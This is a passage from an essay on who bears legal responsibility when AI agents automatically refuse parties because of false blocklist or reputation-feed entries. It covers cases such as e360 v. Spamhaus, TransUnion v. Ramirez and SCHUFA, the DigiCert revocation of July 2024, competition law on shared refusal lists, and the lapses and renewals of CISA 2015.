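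Individual appeals are too slow when a faulty detector has produced thousands of wrong entries. Lewis and Sergeant describe a popular spam list that handles this by switching off the detector, deleting every entry it created, and publishing an explanation. A publisher can do the same only if it recorded which detector produced each entry.

### Who caused the refusal

Once the listing is gone, the translator's operator may want compensation, and at least five parties could have contributed to the refusal.

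| Party | What it controls | Records that would show its part |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Whether the report is true and complete | The signed report and the evidence for it |
| Publisher | The criteria, the checks, and the speed of corrections | The reason for the listing, the checks made, and the appeals received |
| Aggregator | Which feeds it copies and what it changes | The original entry beside the version it passed on |
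| Agent developer | How the software compares keys and what it does by default | The software version and its default settings |
| Operator | Which feeds the agent uses and what a match can trigger | The settings, the entry as the agent received it, and what the agent did |

Lewis and Sergeant place the responsibility on the subscriber. They regard a listing as the publisher's opinion and point out that a list without subscribers doesn't block anything. This argument is reasonable for a mail administrator who has read a list's policies and chosen to use it. It is less convincing for someone who bought an agent with a feed already switched on, because the developer made the choice and the buyer may not know that the feed exists.

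Suppose a competitor falsely reports that the translator "may have kept a deposit". The publisher adds an entry with a confidence of 40 out of 100. An aggregator copies the entry but drops the number. The developer's software treats a missing number as certainty, and the customer's operator never changed that setting. The translator loses a job that it would have kept, despite the competitor's lie, if either the aggregator or the developer had been more careful. An investigator who could compare the entry at each step would see where the claim began to be treated as certain.

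Without those records, each party can blame the next. The entry the agent acted on is the easiest to lose, because a feed may change every few minutes. Operators should save that entry whenever their agents refuse someone.

### Suing the publisher

The best-known lawsuit against a blocklist shows how hard it is for a listed party to recover its losses. In 2006 the marketing company e360 Insight and its owner, David Linhardt, sued Spamhaus in Illinois over repeated listings, claiming defamation and interference with their existing contracts and prospective business. Spamhaus, based in the UK, answered the suit, then withdrew its answer and accepted a default judgment. The court therefore ruled for e360 without deciding whether the listings were justified.

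Linhardt put the loss at $11,715,000. According to a later ruling in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, $9,250,000 of this was for lost opportunities with prospective customers, and the court awarded the full amount without challenge. Spamhaus then rejoined the case. According to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), the Seventh Circuit upheld the default on the first appeal but threw out the damages and an injunction, because Linhardt's affidavit alone couldn't establish the loss with reasonable certainty.

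The lower court then awarded $27,002, which the Seventh Circuit cut to $3 on the second appeal. Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011) explains that the lower court had properly excluded most of e360's evidence, and that e360 had calculated lost revenue when it should have calculated lost profit. If the translator loses $10,000 in orders because of refusals, and those orders would have cost $9,000 to fulfil, its lost profit is $1,000.

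Spamhaus (2011) called the result a victory. But the case took five years, and because liability was decided by default, the courts did not rule on when a wrong listing is defamatory.

US publishers also have a defence that played no part in the Spamhaus case because Spamhaus defaulted. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies that give people the technical means to block material they consider "otherwise objectionable". *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (Rymer and Fisher, 2009) applied it to security software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed its programs and accepted advertising. Kaspersky's software classed those programs as adware and blocked them. Zango complained that customers who clicked "Allow" still couldn't install its software, while rival security products let them ignore the warning.

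Judge Rymer's opinion for the Ninth Circuit held that Kaspersky was immune. The law covers software that filters content if it gives multiple users access to a server. Kaspersky's customers connected to its update servers to fetch new malware definitions, so its software met that condition. A publisher whose subscribers download a blocklist from its server might qualify the same way. But the law is about blocking "material", and an agent that wants to buy or sell something is not obviously material.

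Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company might use the immunity to block competitors. The same court, the Ninth Circuit, faced that problem in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a dispute between two makers of security software. Malwarebytes had flagged Enigma's programs as potentially unwanted, and Enigma said Malwarebytes did so to hurt a rival. The court held that "otherwise objectionable" doesn't cover software that a provider objects to for anticompetitive reasons.

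In a second ruling, in 2023, the court held that calling Enigma's programs "malicious" and "threats" could be a false statement of fact, while calling them "potentially unwanted programs" was an opinion. In both rulings, the court decided only that Enigma's case could go ahead, not that Malwarebytes had acted in bad faith.

The second ruling gives publishers a reason to prefer vague labels, which don't help subscribers. A publisher could instead state what it can prove, such as "Three customers reported paying and receiving nothing". This is more useful than "malicious" or "potentially unwanted", and the publisher can defend it with the three reports.

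### Scores and mistaken matches

Publishers of reputation scores often say they only supply information and others make the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA outlined the method but kept the weights secret.

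EU data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that the bank using its score had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective way to challenge the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

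The same reasoning could apply to a publisher whose score for a freelance translator's agent leads other agents to refuse the freelancer's work. It wouldn't help a translation company, because the law protects only natural persons. It would matter less to a publisher whose subscribers treat the score as one piece of evidence among many.

The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) arose from a false name match. TransUnion, a credit agency, sold an extra check that warned lenders if a customer might be on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. The software compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because two names on the list resembled his. ClawSec's sample script matches names about as loosely, but TransUnion could have avoided most of its errors by also comparing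 dates of birth.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them over $60 million. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent reports on them to possible lenders. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no real injury, because nobody outside TransUnion had seen their alerts. It compared an unsent alert to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a drawer.

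It isn't clear how this would apply to a downloaded blocklist. The publisher has sent the translator's entry to every subscriber, but their software may never have looked it up. The translator would have a much stronger case if it could show that a subscriber had refused it, which is another reason for subscribers to name the listing when they refuse.

The case also suggests that a lawsuit may not be enough to make a publisher careful. Sandra Cortez had already won damages from TransUnion over a similar false match, and an appeals court upheld the finding against the company in August 2010. TransUnion was still matching on names alone in early 2011. One person's award may have been too small to make a large company change its software.

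### Blaming the agent

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in court that the system caused it autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the blame. The operator who refused the translator could therefore blame the publisher for the false entry, but couldn't escape responsibility by saying that its agent relied on the entry autonomously.

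The law doesn't create a new right to compensation. Operators are normally free to turn down business, so the translator would still need a claim the courts recognise, such as breach of contract. It will often have one if an operator ends an existing contract because of a false listing, but rarely if an operator it has never dealt with refuses its business.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was negligent. If a court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence and it refuses, the court will presume the software was defective.

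The directive won't help the translator, because it compensates only people, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover lost orders or data used for work. It could help someone whose agent follows a false advisory, deletes a harmless component and destroys family photographs along with it. That person could claim against the agent's maker. They might also have a claim against the feed's publisher, because the directive covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

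### The DigiCert revocation of July 2024

Lawsuits can also delay a correction that everyone in the chain wants to make. DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, checks that a customer controls a domain before issuing a certificate for it. In one version of the check, the customer adds a random code to the domain's records. The code should start with an underscore, but DigiCert's software had left it out. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) explains that the omission might have let people obtain certificates for domains they didn't control, and that industry rules require an authority to revoke certificates within 24 hours of learning that such a check is unreliable.

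The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to heise's *DigiCert*. The incident report by Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, gives this timeline, in UTC:

- **29 July, 22:36:** DigiCert told customers that it would revoke the certificates within 24 hours.
- **30 July, 11:33:** It learned that a customer had asked a court to stop it.
- **30 July, 19:01:** The court granted a temporary restraining order, less than four hours before the deadline.
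- **30 July, 19:52:** DigiCert postponed the revocations to 3 August.
- **3 August:** It revoked the certificates, five days after the notice.

The customer was Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefits. A temporary restraining order is a short-term ban that a court can grant in an emergency, sometimes after hearing only one side. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and expose Alegeus to penalties and lawsuits. It also argued that a short delay would do DigiCert no harm, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that DigiCert had broken its contract to provide valid certificates.

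According to the presentation, though, the court didn't see all the contract documents. Alegeus's main services agreement with DigiCert apparently contained nothing relevant about revocation, but under industry rules, customers must accept that a certificate authority can revoke a certificate immediately when the rules require it. The court also heard little about why the public benefits from quick revocation.

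The order is the most famous part of the case, but DigiCert later said it had covered only one certificate (discussion beginning with Holland, *DigiCert*). DigiCert delayed the rest because operators of critical services couldn't replace theirs in time. It tried to work out which customers had exceptional reasons, but the requests overwhelmed its staff, so it gave nearly everyone until 3 August. Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks.

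Many customers also didn't see a warning within the 24 hours, even though DigiCert used email, phone calls, its status page and a notice in its account system. Some took the email for a scam. A blocklist publisher can expect to do worse, because it usually has no contact details for the agents it accuses, while DigiCert had them for all its customers.

Alegeus settled for a seven-day postponement on 1 August, before the court could hold a full hearing. heise warned that any revocation might now lead to a lawsuit, and *Bug 1910322* records that other customers had begun legal action. But the court never made a final ruling that revocation was a breach of contract. To grant the order, it only had to find that Alegeus was likely to succeed.

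An issuer of agent credentials could face a similar order after revoking the credentials of a hijacked agent that a hospital relies on. Its position would be stronger if its main contract stated when it can revoke without notice. It should also make replacements easy, since the most common reason for delay at DigiCert was that customers still replaced certificates by hand. The certificate industry has since adopted *Ballot SC-089*, which requires authorities to maintain a plan for mass revocations and learn from tests of it. Authorities had to confirm by 1 December 2025 that they had a plan.

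### When competitors refuse together

Some people in the certificate industry wanted to discourage further lawsuits. The CA/Browser Forum presentation lists options including publishing the domains of customers who sue and treating their applications as high-risk. A contributor to the discussion *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* proposed that certificate authorities drop customers who sue them and refuse those who have sued other authorities. Competing authorities that agreed to use such a blocklist of litigants could be breaking competition law.

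A business is usually free to refuse to deal with anyone, but it is much less free to agree on a refusal with its competitors. In 1914 the US Supreme Court ruled against associations of lumber retailers that circulated a list of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. Although the retailers had not promised to boycott anyone on the list, the court inferred a conspiracy because the obvious purpose of circulating it was to get members to stop buying from those wholesalers.

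Sharing names is not always illegal. In 1925 the court considered a case in which cement makers exchanged information about building contractors. Some contractors had been ordering more cement than their jobs required, to take advantage of old prices. The court found no violation, because the makers were protecting themselves against fraud and had not agreed on how to treat any contractor.

By these standards, rival marketplaces can probably warn each other about an agent that steals deposits, provided each decides for itself what to do. Listing an agent for charging too little would put them in serious legal trouble. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a scheme that requires its members to block every listed agent. In 1985 the US Supreme Court declined to rule that a buying cooperative had automatically broken the law by expelling a member without explanation. It first wanted to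 know whether the cooperative had market power or controlled something that businesses needed to compete. A mandatory list run by three small marketplaces would therefore worry a court less than one run by companies that handle most of the market. EU law also prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

Automatic refusals make it harder to tell independent decisions from an agreement. A thousand operators who each leave their agents' default feed switched on have not obviously agreed to anything, but a court might find an agreement among competing developers who chose that default together.

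### Protection for sharing indicators

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind the government's indicator exchange, removes some of these risks. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists the protections that companies lost when the Act expired on 30 September 2025, including limits on lawsuits over sharing, an exemption from competition law, and limits on how regulators can use the information. The Act also exempts shared information from public records requests. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that companies don't give up legal privilege by sharing.

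These protections are in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress revived the Act after the lapse, let it reach another expiry date on 30 January 2026, and renewed it on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill. Retroactive protection helps a company that has already shared information, but a lawyer who has to approve a report during a lapse can't rely on it.

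Even in force, the Act would cover only part of what an agent feed might publish. A warning that an agent is probing other companies' servers would probably count as a threat indicator, but a warning that it accepts deposits and never delivers probably wouldn't, because that is ordinary fraud. The Act protects sharing and receiving an indicator, so it doesn't excuse an operator who breaks a contract because of a false one. It exempts the exchange of indicators from competition law but states that it doesn't permit boycotts.

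### Whether liability makes publishers careful or silent

The argument for liability is that publishers otherwise have too little reason to avoid false listings. Subscribers notice when a list omits a thief, because they lose money, but they rarely notice when it includes an honest agent, because they hire someone else. The wrongly listed agent bears nearly all the loss, and it isn't the publisher's customer. Making the publisher pay for false listings would give it a reason to spend money on checking reports and answering appeals.

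The argument against holding publishers liable for false listings is that they can be sued over true ones as well. Suppose a publisher gains $100 from adding an entry and would owe $10,000 in damages if the entry were false. It will then publish any entry it thinks has less than a 1% chance of being false, which may be the caution lawmakers want. Now suppose each entry also has a one in 200 chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend, whoever wins. That adds $250 to the expected cost of every entry, which is more than the $100 gain, so the publisher does better by publishing nothing, even about agents it knows to be thieves.

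Defence costs also give a publisher more reason to fear listing a rich company with lawyers than a small translator who can't afford to sue, so the threat of liability may protect the wrong parties.

Legal threats can also discourage criticism without a lawsuit. During the argument over the restraining order, an executive at Sectigo, a rival certificate authority, repeatedly used Mozilla's public forum to question DigiCert's conduct. Holland, Sectigo's general counsel, reported that DigiCert's lawyers sent a letter demanding that the statements stop and mentioning possible legal action. DigiCert replied that it wanted to keep the discussion honest and prevent competitors from abusing the forum. Sectigo published the letter and kept asking questions, but Holland pointed out that a smaller critic might have gone quiet. A Mozilla representative warned that actions that chill participation are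 "deeply damaging".

DigiCert's worry had some basis, since the earlier cases of poisoning show that competitors can use accusations to harm each other. But a legal threat is about as effective against a true accusation as against a false one.

A compromise would protect publishers that follow their stated criteria in good faith, but make them liable if they ignore evidence that an entry is wrong. Ordinary mistakes would then not bankrupt honest publishers, and the translator could force a decision by sending its delivery records. The Enigma rulings are already a step toward this compromise, because they withhold immunity from companies that block rivals for anticompetitive reasons.

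Thieves could send complaints too, and a publisher worried about liability might remove any disputed entry. To prevent this, the law should let a publisher keep a disputed entry without liability if it has examined the complaint and recorded its reasons. This would add work for publishers, and some volunteers might quit. But a publisher with no one to read appeals probably shouldn't run a list that agents act on automatically.
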